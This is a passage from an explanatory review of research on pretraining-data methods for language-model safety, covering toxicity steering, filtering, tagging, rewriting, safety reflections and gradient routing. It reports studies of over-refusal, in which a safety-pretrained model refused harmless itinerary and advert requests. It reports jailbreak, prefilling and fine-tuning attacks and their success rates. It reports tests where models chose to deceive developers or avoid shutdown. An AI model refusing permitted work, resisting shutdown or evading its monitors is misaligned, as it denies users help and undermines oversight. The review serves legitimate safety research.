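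Li and colleagues fitted a separate probe to each attention head, a component that gathers information from earlier words. Probes on the model trained on 25% 4chan text were about one percentage point more accurate on average than probes on the clean model (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The 4chan model also had more heads whose probes were unusually accurate, which matters because the next experiment intervened on a small number of heads.

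### Steering a model away from toxicity

The weights of a probe define a direction in the space of activations, and moving along it makes the text look more or less toxic to the probe. Steering shifts the activations in the less toxic direction while the model writes. If h is the list of activations, v the toxicity direction (scaled to length 1) and α the strength of the intervention, then steering replaces h with

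h′ = h − αv

Steering can also disturb other features the model represents. Suppose sarcasm has the direction u, and the model computes its strength as u·h. Steering changes that value by −α(u·v). If the two directions are perpendicular, u·v is zero and sarcasm is unaffected. If they nearly coincide, steering away from toxicity also steers away from sarcasm.

A model has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so some must overlap. Li and colleagues suspected that rare features overlap most. They tested this on a tiny model with 12 features in four dimensions and found that a feature's largest overlap with any other fell as its share of the training data rose. By analogy, a model that has seen little toxic text may store toxicity in a direction that it shares with harmless features, so steering along that direction would affect those features too.

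The next table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan text. Toxicity runs from 0 to 100. Prediction loss is measured on ordinary web text, so an increase indicates collateral damage.

| Model | Steering | Toxicity on ToxiGen | Toxicity on Real Toxicity Prompts | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
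| Clean | Medium | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the 4chan model is more toxic than the clean model. On ToxiGen, weak steering makes it less toxic than the clean model under strong steering, with much less damage to its predictions. The two models are practically tied on Real Toxicity Prompts, a set of unfinished sentences that tend to get toxic endings. The 4chan model with medium steering has a toxicity score of 14.28 at a loss of 2.85, and the clean model with strong steering has a score of 13.33 at a loss of 2.88.

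Steering at the medium and strong settings hurt the 4chan model's predictions more than the clean model's. This also doesn't fit the theory very well, because a cleaner toxicity direction should have reduced the damage. The same setting may push the 4chan model harder.

Steered toxicity on ToxiGen was lowest at 10% 4chan text and rose again beyond that, though it stayed below the clean model's level. Changing the share of 4chan text is much like changing its sampling weight, so this is the closest any of these studies comes to testing downweighting, and an intermediate weight did better than either extreme. The best share could easily differ in a larger model, and Li and colleagues advise developers to find it by experiment.

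The gap between the two models varied with other kinds of safety training. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, lowered ToxiGen toxicity to 38.86 for the clean model and 27.45 for the 10% model. After ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the two models scored almost the same, at 39.27 and 37.62. With strong steering, automatically generated jailbreaks for 200 harmful prompts succeeded 46% of the time against the clean model and 38.5% against the 4chan model. This difference of 15 prompts could be due to chance.

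This control helps only while the steering is on. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can switch the steering off, and would then have the more toxic of the two models.

### Training on only the safest text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Pratyush Maini and colleagues graded web text for harm from 0 to 5 and pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model only on text graded 0. Attacks succeeded against this model 43.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for a model pretrained on the raw data.

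They measured this after two further rounds of training. The first taught the models to follow instructions and included examples of refusing harmful requests. The second fine-tuned them on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, because harmless fine-tuning often weakens a model's refusals. This second round nearly quadrupled the attack success rate of the model with standard pretraining. The 43.8% and 38.8% therefore reflect both how well the models learned to refuse and how well those refusals survived the math fine-tuning.

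Maini and colleagues attribute the five-point gap to the model never having seen unsafe patterns and so not having learned how to respond to them. In a figure caption they call this only the likely cause, and the experiment doesn't rule out others. Keeping only text graded 0 also removes mildly sensitive text, which makes the training data much less varied. The model did see harmful requests with suitable refusals during safety training. Nobody checked whether it could classify the requests it complied with, so it may have recognized them as harmful and complied anyway.

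Image generators lose safety in a similar way. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on only safe data raised the rate of unsafe images for every pretraining mixture, whether or not it contained unsafe images. Some loss of safety evidently happens regardless of what a model saw in pretraining, and a filtered language model could lose safety faster for reasons unrelated to its ability to recognize harm.

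O'Brien and colleagues retested two of the *Safety Pretraining* models, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered model was substantially more vulnerable to few-shot attacks, in which the prompt contains examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. It was slightly more resistant to fine-tuning on harmful answers. A developer's judgment of filtering would therefore depend on which attack seemed more likely.

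### Medical models that refused more often

Rathi and Radford provide the strongest evidence against the claim. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, they removed medical text from pretraining to test whether a model that knows almost no medicine can still learn to refuse medical questions.

They took their 1.8-billion-parameter models, already trained to chat, and fine-tuned them to refuse common health questions in one sentence and to answer ordinary requests on other subjects normally. They then tested the models on new prompts of both kinds and repeated the training with three random seeds.

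The model trained with medical tokens removed refused health questions at twice the rate of the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The unfiltered model must therefore have refused at most half of the health questions, so the fine-tuning had not trained it well to refuse them. More training might have narrowed the gap.

Other filters did not share this advantage. With loss masking, which leaves the medical words visible as context, the model refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions, so it had hardly learned the distinction. But when Rathi and Radford repeated the experiment using a single special token for refusals instead of a written sentence, the document-filtered model rarely refused ordinary requests and refused only slightly fewer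 health questions than the unfiltered model. Its earlier poor results may have come largely from difficulty learning to write the refusals.

Linear probes could separate medical from non-medical tokens almost as well in filtered models as in the unfiltered one, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. But probes on the token-filtered models did much worse at telling neurology papers from infectious disease papers. Rathi and Radford ran this second test only on models with 61 million parameters, about a thirtieth the size of their largest, so it is unclear whether that gap also narrows with scale.

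### Unfamiliar topics and harmful uses

Rathi and Radford suggest that their results are compatible with the toxicity studies because the tasks differ in difficulty. After token removal, a model can learn to refuse medical questions by detecting words that rarely appeared in its training data. Toxic text usually lacks this signal. A sentence such as "you people are all the same" contains only common words, which appear many times in harmless contexts in the filtered data. To recognize the insult, the model has to identify how someone is using the words.

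Two of the paper's results support this explanation. Loss masking lets the model become familiar with medical words, which should weaken the novelty signal. The advantage in refusals disappeared under loss masking, as this predicts. Novelty also cannot separate neurology from infectious disease, because the words of both are unfamiliar, and the probes did badly at telling the two apart.

The results from Longpre and colleagues fit the explanation less well. A strict toxicity filter lowered scores on ToxiGen only from 91.1 to 90.2, although ToxiGen contains many implicit insults made of ordinary words and should have become much harder. Scores fell most on DynaHate, a set of deliberately difficult hate speech, where they dropped from 84.2 to 75.6 in the hardest round. ToxiGen is machine-written and may have more regular patterns, so fine-tuning on labeled examples may have been enough to make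 up for the filter there. The explanation is plausible, but none of these studies tested the same models on both topic and harmful use.

The model in the medical experiment was also meant to refuse an entire subject, which few developers want. A public chatbot should usually tell a parent which cleaning products are dangerous to mix and refuse to help someone who says they want to poison a neighbor. Both requests involve the same chemical names, so a model that refuses whatever looks unfamiliar would turn away the parent too. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) builds a small artificial medical world with both well-meaning and malicious users and argues that models can learn unsafe behavior there even from safe data.

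O'Brien and colleagues instead distinguish knowledge from propensities. They suspect that exposure to harmful text helps only with propensities, such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests, because these require no precise facts. Facts about pathogens come from few documents, so a filter can remove them. Their retest of the *Safety Pretraining* models supports this, although those models were small and, as they note, the result may not hold for large ones.

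Both explanations could be right, and together they suggest that recognizing harm matters most for the kinds of harm that filtering prevents least well. A filtered model that doesn't recognize a request for a dangerous laboratory procedure will probably give a useless answer because it lacks the facts, but one that doesn't recognize a request for racist abuse can comply using ordinary vocabulary. One exception is a filtered model with a search tool, which could find the missing facts and would then need to recognize the danger. O'Brien and colleagues' biology models had no instruction training, so their experiments don't show whether such a model would refuse.

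### Which ability did each study measure?

| Ability | Evidence | Effect of removing or withholding the text |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying harm | Longpre and colleagues; Li and colleagues | Worse, though only slightly under moderate filtering |
| Refusing | *Safety Pretraining*; *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* | Worse after math training in the first; better with token removal in the second |
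| Explaining harm | None of these studies | Unknown |
| Drawing fine distinctions | *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* | Worse between medical subfields, in very small models |

The last row concerns distinctions between subjects, but none of these studies measured whether filtering makes a model worse at telling a harmful use of a subject from a legitimate one, the distinction that matters most for refusals. Evidence is also missing on how well models explain why a request is unsafe. Maini and colleagues conclude that their full method, which adds rewritten text and moral lessons, improves this understanding, but their evidence is a lower attack success rate, and a model can refuse correctly without being able to give a good reason.

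### Would the effect survive in a large model?

All the language models pretrained by Longpre and colleagues, Li and colleagues, Maini and colleagues, and Rathi and Radford had fewer than two billion parameters. As of late 2026, neither the toxicity results nor the medical refusal results appear to have been replicated at a larger scale. The image models in *No Safe Dose* have up to 3.6 billion parameters, but that study measures unsafe output, so its results provide little evidence about whether models recognize harm.

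The case for keeping harmful text could be weaker for larger training corpora, because filters miss some of it. If 1% of a 20-trillion-token corpus is toxic and a filter catches 98% of the toxic text, about 4 billion toxic tokens remain, around twice as many as Li and colleagues added in their best mixture. If recognition depends on the amount of toxic text a model reads, an ordinary filter would leave plenty. If it depends on the share, the filtered corpus would be only 0.02% toxic, far below the 10% that worked best in the small models. The existing experiments cannot separate these possibilities because they varied amount and share together.

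Later training also affects how well a model recognizes harm. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) tested several language models on ToxiGen and found that the versions trained to follow instructions consistently detected toxicity better than their base models. Such training could make up for some of what a pretraining filter removes. Fine-tuning on a few detection tasks did not fully make up for the strictest filtering in Longpre and colleagues' models, but modern instruction training is much more extensive.

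A developer can also get some of the benefit of exposure to harmful text without exposing the main model. For toxicity detection, Longpre and colleagues recommend training on data from which the least toxic text has been removed, which gave their best scores on every identification test. A company could train a separate classifier that way and pretrain its chatbot on filtered text. The classifier would flag toxic text, and its tendency to generate such text would not matter because it would never write responses to users. The chatbot would still have to explain its refusals and judge ambiguous requests itself, and there is almost no evidence on how much filtering weakens those two abilities.

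## How can a model train on harmful text without learning to produce it?

In ordinary pretraining, a model learns to understand text and to imitate it in the same step, so training on thousands of insults makes it better at recognizing insults and also more likely to write them. Researchers have tried several ways to separate these effects. The mildest methods change only how much the model learns from the text, while others mark the text, rewrite it or add new text.

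### Lowering the weight

The most direct test of lower loss weights comes from Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They pretrained small models with 124 million parameters to avoid toxic text, personal information or badly formatted Python code. In the toxicity experiments, a classifier gave each sentence a probability t of being toxic. One of the methods they compared, reward-weighted regression, multiplies the loss on the sentence by

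w = exp(−t/β)

A sentence with t = 0 keeps its full weight of 1. If β is 0.5, a sentence with t = 0.9 gets a weight of about 0.17. A smaller β brings that weight closer to 0, which would remove the sentence from training.

In Korbak and colleagues' experiments, downweighting reduced unwanted output only slightly and made the models noticeably less capable. A variant that compares each sentence's score with the model's own estimate did about as badly. Deleting the lowest-scoring documents was the best or second-best method for reducing unwanted output, although it reduced capability the most on two of the three tasks. Li and colleagues found a benefit from an intermediate share of 4chan text, but only after they steered the model away from toxicity while it was generating text. Korbak and colleagues' downweighted models were not steered this way, so whatever they learned from the toxic sentences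 could show up in their output.

With these weights, the model still learns at 17% of normal strength from a harmless sentence that the classifier wrongly scores at 0.9, and at full strength from a toxic sentence scored at zero.

Weighting training examples can also repair damage from a filter. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes removing violent and sexual images from the training data of DALL·E 2, its text-to-image model. OpenAI set its filters to catch as much as possible, reasoning that it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, mostly images that broke no rule. They also made the word "woman" 14% less frequent in the captions, but "man" only 6% less frequent. A model trained on the filtered data produced almost only images of men when prompted with "a ceo".

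To correct this, OpenAI trained a classifier to guess whether an image came from the original dataset or the filtered one. Each remaining image then received the weight

w = P(original | image) / P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives an image a 0.8 probability of coming from the original dataset, the image's weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4, which has the same effect as showing it to the model four times. The classifier has to be fairly crude. A very accurate one would learn the filter's own rule and give every remaining image the same weight, because they all passed the filter. With the weights applied, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within 1% of their original levels.

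Giving similar photographs more weight restores proportions but does not recover a wrongly deleted photograph. Large weights might also encourage copying, since OpenAI found that earlier models reproduced images with many near-duplicates in the training data. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that for the next version, OpenAI loosened its broad filters and added narrower ones for subjects such as hateful imagery, which gave it more training data and reduced the bias against images of women.

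### Changing the loss word by word

Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, propose a method called SLUNG, which changes the loss only on the harmful words. A classifier gives each token xᵢ a label rᵢ, which is 1 if the token is high-risk and 0 if it is not. The model then minimizes

L = −Σᵢ [ rᵢ·f(xᵢ) + (1 − rᵢ)·log p(xᵢ) ]

where p(xᵢ) is the probability that the model gives to the token after reading everything before it. Low-risk tokens get the usual loss. For high-risk tokens, Wang and colleagues tested two choices of f:

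- **Masked:** f(xᵢ) = 0, which is the loss masking described earlier.
- **Unlikelihood:** f(xᵢ) = log(1 − p(xᵢ)), so the loss grows with the probability that the model gives to the token, and training pushes that probability down.

The flagged tokens stay visible as context in both versions. Suppose a sentence describes someone using a slur and then getting banned from a forum. The model isn't trained to produce the slur, but it does learn to predict the ban, which is easier if it has learned that the slur is offensive.

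Wang and colleagues tested this on OLMo 1B, an open model whose developers had already filtered toxic text out of its training data. They trained a nearly finished copy on a final 4 billion tokens, about 212 million of which came from Reddit documents that had failed the toxicity filter. These documents contained 97 million tokens of harmless sentences, 81 million of possibly toxic ones and 34 million of definitely toxic ones. One comparison model trained on all this text with the ordinary loss, and another trained on only the harmless Reddit sentences.

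The model trained with the ordinary loss wrote significantly more toxic text than any of the others. Both versions of SLUNG avoided most of that increase. Linear probes also detected toxic comments more accurately in the SLUNG models than in the ordinary-loss model, and after instruction training the SLUNG models still had the better balance between recognizing toxic text and not producing it. Nobody tested whether the SLUNG models refused more harmful requests.

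Training on harmless Reddit sentences did not improve recognition of toxicity. Li and colleagues' 4chan experiment lacked this comparison, but the result makes it more likely that their models learned to detect toxicity from 4chan's toxic content rather than its informal style.

The two versions of SLUNG differ most in how a mislabeled token affects training. With masking, a harmless word that the classifier flags by mistake still serves as context, and the model only gets less training in predicting it. With the unlikelihood loss, the model learns to avoid the word. The effect is strongest for common words, because the model predicts them with confidence. If the model gives a flagged slur a probability p of 0.001, the loss −log(1 − p) is only about 0.001, but for an ordinary word with a probability of 0.9 it is 2.3.

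Wang and colleagues found that applying the unlikelihood loss to possibly toxic sentences slightly degraded the model, so they used it only on definitely toxic ones. Even then, the model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on harmless Reddit text was 17.91, compared with 17.14 for the masked version. In both versions, a toxic token that the classifier misses gets the ordinary loss, so the model learns to write it.

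In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) penalize toxic tokens even more strongly, in effect giving them a weight of −1. They find these tokens with influence functions, which estimate how a little more training on an example would change a model's output. They first tried removing the most influential examples, which worked poorly. Removing half the data cut toxicity by 33% but raised perplexity by 21%. They then scored individual tokens and penalized at most 2% of them, which made models up to ten times less toxic than untreated ones. The improved scores probably account for part of this gain, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of penalizing text instead of removing it.

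The 2% limit protects the model's general performance. The model can keep lowering its loss by making a penalized token less and less likely, so putting a harmless word on the list can do lasting damage. The method also deliberately penalizes the words next to each toxic token, and some of those are bound to be harmless.

A model can still learn what the rest of a text conveys when the loss on some words is changed. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 1B on facts about invented authors while masking the authors' names. The model gave a name in only 4.1% of its answers, compared with 34.3% after ordinary training. But it answered 20.8% of questions fully correctly, compared with 28.2% after ordinary training and 3.5% with no training on these facts.

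This result is encouraging for a developer who worries about copyright, but it raises a concern about dangerous knowledge. A model could learn how to grow a pathogen from a text in which only the pathogen's name is masked, so the developer would have to mask the procedure too.

### Marking harmful text

Conditional training was the most successful method in Korbak and colleagues' comparison. It puts a "good" or "bad" marker in front of each sentence according to the sentence's score, then trains on everything with the ordinary loss. The model learns what kind of text follows each marker. To generate text later, the developer starts it with the "good" marker.

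This cut the average toxicity score of the model's output from 0.0141 to 0.0011, and the model remained about as capable as one trained normally. The method was less reliable under attack. Korbak and colleagues used another language model to write prompts meant to draw out bad output, keeping the most effective ones as examples for the next round. After ten rounds, the tagged model was still up to ten times less toxic than the ordinary one, but its output was getting worse with no clear sign of leveling off.

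*Safety Pretraining* uses a single marker for potentially unsafe content. Maini and colleagues inserted it at random points in flagged text, at 5% of the positions, and never in safe text. A model trained this way predicts the marker when its own writing is becoming harmful, and a procedure called SafeBeam uses these predictions:

1. The model keeps several partial answers and extends each with its most likely next tokens.
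2. For every extended answer, it calculates the probability that the marker would come next.
3. SafeBeam discards the half with the highest probabilities.
4. From the rest, it keeps the answers that the model finds most likely, and repeats the process.

After fine-tuning on math problems, a model trained with the marker throughout pretraining complied with about 8% of harmful requests. The rate was about 30% when the marker appeared only in instruction training. The 8% figure matches the result for the full method, which also includes rewritten text and refusals, so the marker's timing may explain only part of the gap.

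Chen and colleagues object to tagging because a jailbreak might draw out the knowledge, but this objection applies to both methods. Wang and colleagues note that the risk is greatest with an open-weight model, whose users can manipulate the markers, for instance by starting the text with "bad".

*Beyond Safe Data* tested the released *Safety Pretraining* model with a prefilling attack, which writes the first 20 characters of a harmful answer and lets the model continue. The model produced harmful content 60.91% of the time, almost as often as a model without pretraining safeguards (64.24%). After the model was fine-tuned on harmful answers, attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time, even with SafeBeam.

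The seriousness of this problem depends on the kind of harm. Anyone can write an insult, so a model that knows many insults but normally avoids them adds little danger. A tagged weapons protocol, however, becomes dangerous once somebody bypasses the tag. Downweighting has a milder form of the same problem, because the model learns less from each copy of a dangerous text but could still learn the content from many copies.

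If the classifier tags a harmless page by mistake, the model still learns the page's facts, but it also learns to associate the subject with danger and may avoid that subject when steered. The developer can weaken the steering without retraining. If the classifier misses a harmful page, conditional training labels the page "good", and the model learns from it as an example of what to write.

### Rewriting, refusals and moral lessons

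Rewriting replaces the harmful text with a new version meant to keep the facts. In *Safety Pretraining*, an 8-billion-parameter language model rewrote web pages graded 1 to 3 for harm in formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures, adding context and explanations of the risks. Maini and colleagues turned pages graded 4 or 5 into conversations in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant refuses and explains why. They then converted these conversations into educational articles, which they call moral education.

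Maini and colleagues added these materials one at a time and measured the attack success rate after fine-tuning on math. With raw web data, the rate was 38.8%. Using only the safest text raised the rate, but mixing in the rewritten pages lowered it to 33.6%. Adding the refusals lowered it to 25.1%, and adding moral education lowered it to 20.0%. They credit moral education with the largest gain, but it lowered the rate by 5.1 points, less than the 8.5 points from adding the refusals. Each step kept the material from the steps before, so it is unclear how well moral education would work alone.

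Rewriting a harmless page unnecessarily can lose detail. One of the paper's examples is a page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the rewritten version, a child asks about an old picture of people hanging from trees, and a parent explains that it shows a painful part of the country's history. The printed part of the conversation leaves out the place and the year. Rewriting a weapons protocol has the opposite problem if it preserves the facts, because the facts themselves are dangerous.

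Training on many refusals could also make a model refuse too much. Maini and colleagues did not find this when they tested harmless requests on controversial subjects. *Beyond Safe Data* tested the released *Safety Pretraining* model on everyday requests and got a helpfulness score of 88.66%, compared with 93.67% for a model with ordinary pretraining. The *Safety Pretraining* model refused to write a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style and an advertisement for diapers. The two models were also fine-tuned differently, so pretraining may not be the only cause of the difference.

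*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) varied when the rewritten text, refusals and tags entered training. Its 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on only safe text for the first 0, 20, 60 or 100% of 600 billion tokens, then on the treated mixture. Before fine-tuning, the models that switched at 20% or 60% were the safest under standard text generation, and the model that never switched was the least safe. With SafeBeam, using the treated mixture from the start worked best, probably because the model had more time to learn what the marker meant. Earlier starts also made models more willing to answer harmless requests, which suggests refusals in pretraining do not necessarily cause over-refusal.

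A later start also means less treated text, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effects of timing and amount. It still adds to the evidence that training on only safe text can backfire. However, several of the researchers also worked on *Safety Pretraining* and used its datasets, so this is not independent confirmation.

### Inserting safety judgments

*Beyond Safe Data* compares inserted safety judgments with filtering and rewriting in an artificial medical world called MedSafetyWorld. The world has 10,000 invented drugs and 1,500 outcomes, some of them dangerous. Stating that drug B causes heart failure is benign, because patients need to know about side effects, but naming drug B when asked what causes heart failure is harmful, because it tells a poisoner what to use.

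The researchers trained models with 135 million parameters on text about these drugs and then taught them to refuse the harmful questions. The table shows how often the models answered such questions anyway, first under a prefilling attack and then after fine-tuning on harmless data.

| Treatment of the pretraining text | Prefilling attack | Harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering: delete statements that go from a dangerous outcome to a drug | 30.6% | 43.2% |
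| Stricter filtering: delete every mention of dangerous outcomes | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| Rewriting: keep those statements but describe the outcome as dangerous | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Reflection: filter as in the first row and insert safety judgments | 7.6% | 2.2% |

Filtering failed because a model trained on the statement that drug B causes heart failure can reverse it, having trained on many such reversals with safe outcomes. Rewriting did even worse, probably because the rewritten statements still named the drug.

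Stricter filtering stopped the attacks, but accuracy on permitted questions fell from 73.46% to 53.89%. With reflection, accuracy was 75.00%. Some of the permitted questions are about dangerous side effects, facts that the stricter filter deletes, so the drop probably reflects those missing facts more than a general loss of ability.

The reflection method, Safety Reflection Pretraining, splits every document into segments of up to about 100 words. A small safety classifier labels each segment "Safe" or "Unsafe", adding a category such as violence if it is unsafe. The label goes into the text right after the segment. An unsafe label comes with a signal that ends the text, so the model learns to stop there. Later fine-tuning examples use the same format.

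The researchers also pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. Under the prefilling attack, the model with reflections in both pretraining and fine-tuning produced harmful content 7.47% of the time. The rate was 17.68% with reflections only in fine-tuning, and 65.45% with reflections only in pretraining, which was no better than having none. Adding reflections to pretraining also raised the share of unsafe responses the model could identify from 80.35% to 91.22%, so practice in judging text can help a model recognize unsafe responses even when its training data is fairly clean.

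None of this removes the knowledge, and the protection depends on the developer keeping control of the model. In the main fine-tuning tests, the researchers mixed about 30 of the model's original instruction-training examples into the attacker's data and prompted the model to begin with a judgment. Without these two measures, which a developer can't enforce on an open-weight model, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 20.75% after harmless fine-tuning and from 7% to 79.5% after harmful fine-tuning.

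If the classifier calls a harmless segment unsafe, the model learns to stop writing when it reaches similar material, and if the classifier calls a harmful segment safe, the model learns to approve of such material. In tests on model responses, the classifier wrongly flagged 3.6% of safe responses and missed 8.7% of unsafe ones. At the same error rates on web text in which 1% of segments were harmful, only about a fifth of its "Unsafe" verdicts would be right. The trained model still scored 96% for helpfulness on everyday requests, slightly better than the model without reflections, so these errors did not make it noticeably more likely to refuse.

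### Adding examples of good behavior

Pretraining data also contains a lot of writing about AI, including science fiction about machines that turn on their makers. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested whether such text makes models behave worse, and whether removing it works better than adding text about well-behaved AI.

The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, followed by 50 billion tokens of higher-quality data. For one model, they used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI, about 9% of the data. Two others trained on unfiltered data plus synthetic documents, equal to about 1% of the training tokens, in which AI systems face high-stakes decisions. The AI chooses well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

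The models then answered questions that describe a situation and offer two actions. One action is misaligned, meaning it goes against the developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often each model chose that action. The synthetic documents covered the same scenarios as the first group of questions but not those in the second.

| Pretraining data | Scenarios in the synthetic documents | Other scenarios |
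|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI helped, but adding examples of good AI behavior helped far more, and doing both worked about as well as adding the examples alone. The blocklist removed favorable accounts of AI along with the alarming ones, so the filtered model had few examples of any kind to learn from. The added documents often show an AI considering a bad option and explaining why it rejects that option, much as the refusals in *Safety Pretraining* explain what is wrong with a request.

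The difference remained after safety training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI ended up behaving better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that the bad examples may have made the behavior easier to target in later training, which resembles what Li and colleagues found with toxic text. But when the bad examples came late in pretraining, the harm persisted through safety training.

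The added documents lowered average scores on seven capability tests by 2 to 4 points. They still worked when the researchers added them only in a short extra round at the end of pretraining. After safety training, the model from that shorter process chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on such documents throughout pretraining. A developer who finds errors in the documents could therefore replace them and repeat only the last stage. A single bad document would probably do little harm, since each scenario had around 2,800 documents. A blocklist error deletes an ordinary page that mentions AI, and undoing that would take more training.

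These results come from one training run per condition, with models choosing between two written options, so they may not predict what a more capable model would do when it can act on its own. Tice and colleagues still see a role for removal. For example, detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning could help a model work out when someone is watching, and adding stories about well-behaved AI would not remove that information.

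## Can harmful knowledge be kept in parts of a model that can be switched off?

Isolation lets a model train on harmful text but steers most of what it learns from that text into a reserved set of parameters. The developer can then switch those parameters off for the public and leave them on for vetted users. Developers don't have this choice if they delete the text before training, and if they tag the text instead, the knowledge stays in every copy of the model.

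### Controlling where a model learns

In ordinary training, the model predicts a passage, and the training software works backward from the errors to calculate a gradient for each parameter. The gradient shows how a small change in that parameter would affect the loss. The software then adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the loss. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed blocking some of these adjustments depending on the text. In the simplest version, item i changes parameter j by

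Δθⱼ = −η·mᵢⱼ·gᵢⱼ

where g is the gradient, η is the step size and m is a mask chosen by the developer. Downweighting shrinks an item's effect on all parameters by the same factor. With gradient routing the factor can differ between parameters, so a virology page can have a mask of 1 in the reserved part and 0 everywhere else. The model still uses all its parameters to predict the page.

Cloud and colleagues tested this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They tried to remove what it learned from stories about forests and trees, which made up a fifth of the data. They added neurons, routed learning from selected words in those stories to them, and deleted them after training. When only some of the tree stories had labels, this method removed more of what the model had learned from them than filtering did, even after retraining on 64 tree stories. The model became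 worse at predicting the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

The reserved part can also capture knowledge that the labels don't cover. In a larger model, Cloud and colleagues routed learning from just 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "PCR", to the reserved part. They deleted that part, repaired the model with a little general training, and retrained it on two hazardous biology texts. Its loss on other hazardous texts was still 0.182 higher than before the deletion, compared with 0.032 higher on ordinary web text. When they excluded the 20 tokens from the measurement, the increase on hazardous texts was 0.171.

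The proposed explanation is absorption. Labeled examples create features in the reserved part that also become active on related unlabeled text, where they improve the model's predictions. The remaining errors are smaller, so the other parameters learn less from that text. DEMix, a rival method, runs unlabeled text through a separate module, where the features from labeled text cannot help. It removed nothing unless every tree story had a label.

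### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a variant called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). In their largest model, it reserves one of the 32 attention heads in every layer, along with 64 of the 4,096 units in the layer's MLP, the component that processes each token separately. The developer sorts the training text into three groups:

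| Training text | During prediction | Parameters that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled harmful | All parameters active | Reserved part only |
| Labeled harmless | Reserved part set to zero | Everything except the reserved part |
| Unlabeled | All parameters active | All |

After training, the developer sets the reserved part to zero. The labeled harmless text has already trained the rest of the model to work without that part. Only confidently labeled text needs to go in the first two groups, and the unlabeled group can be most of the corpus.

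The original method blocked error signals inside the network, which also disturbed learning in other parameters. SGTM calculates all the gradients normally and discards the unwanted ones just before the update. In Shilov and colleagues' tests, this harmed general performance less and removed more of the target knowledge.

### How much do missed examples teach?

A model learns at full strength from the harmful documents that a filter misses. To measure how far absorption reduces this problem, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish standing in for harmful knowledge. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they zeroed the reserved part, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on the English stories and 965,000 Spanish tokens. They call the ratio of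 these two numbers leakage:

965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.0067, or about 0.7%

For filtering, the ratio is 1 by definition. A missed document therefore has an effective weight of about 0.007 in this experiment. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabeled, and it fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

Leakage could be much higher in real use, because hazardous biology shares most of its vocabulary with ordinary biology, while Spanish shares few words with English and is easy to isolate. The measurement may also understate leakage. Deleting parameters can make a model assign extremely low probabilities to some words, which raises the loss even if the knowledge remains. Shilov and colleagues correct for this in their main results but not in the leakage figures.

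They also looked for absorption directly by giving new stories, without masking, to a model trained with complete labels and measuring the size of the gradients relative to the parameters. Spanish stories mostly affected the reserved part, as expected if absorption occurs. But the other parameters received updates of similar size from both languages, so gradient size alone cannot explain why so little Spanish leaked.

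### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

The more realistic test used English Wikipedia and a model with 254 million parameters. Wikipedia's topic classifier supplied the labels, and biology articles made up 3.7% of the tokens. Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with a weak filter, which deleted only the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also deleted articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science.

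With all three methods, the final model predicted biology articles no better than an ordinary model trained with less than 5% of the compute. The table gives losses on other subjects in the same way, so a 38% loss means the model did only as well as an ordinary one trained with 38% less compute. The last column shows how many steps of fine-tuning on biology the model needed to match the ordinary model.

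| Method | Loss on related sciences | Loss on general knowledge | Steps to relearn biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM | 38% | 5% | 350 |
| Strict filter | 67% | −15% | 350 |
| Weak filter | 7% | −10% | 325 |
| RMU (unlearning) | Not reported | Not reported | 50 |

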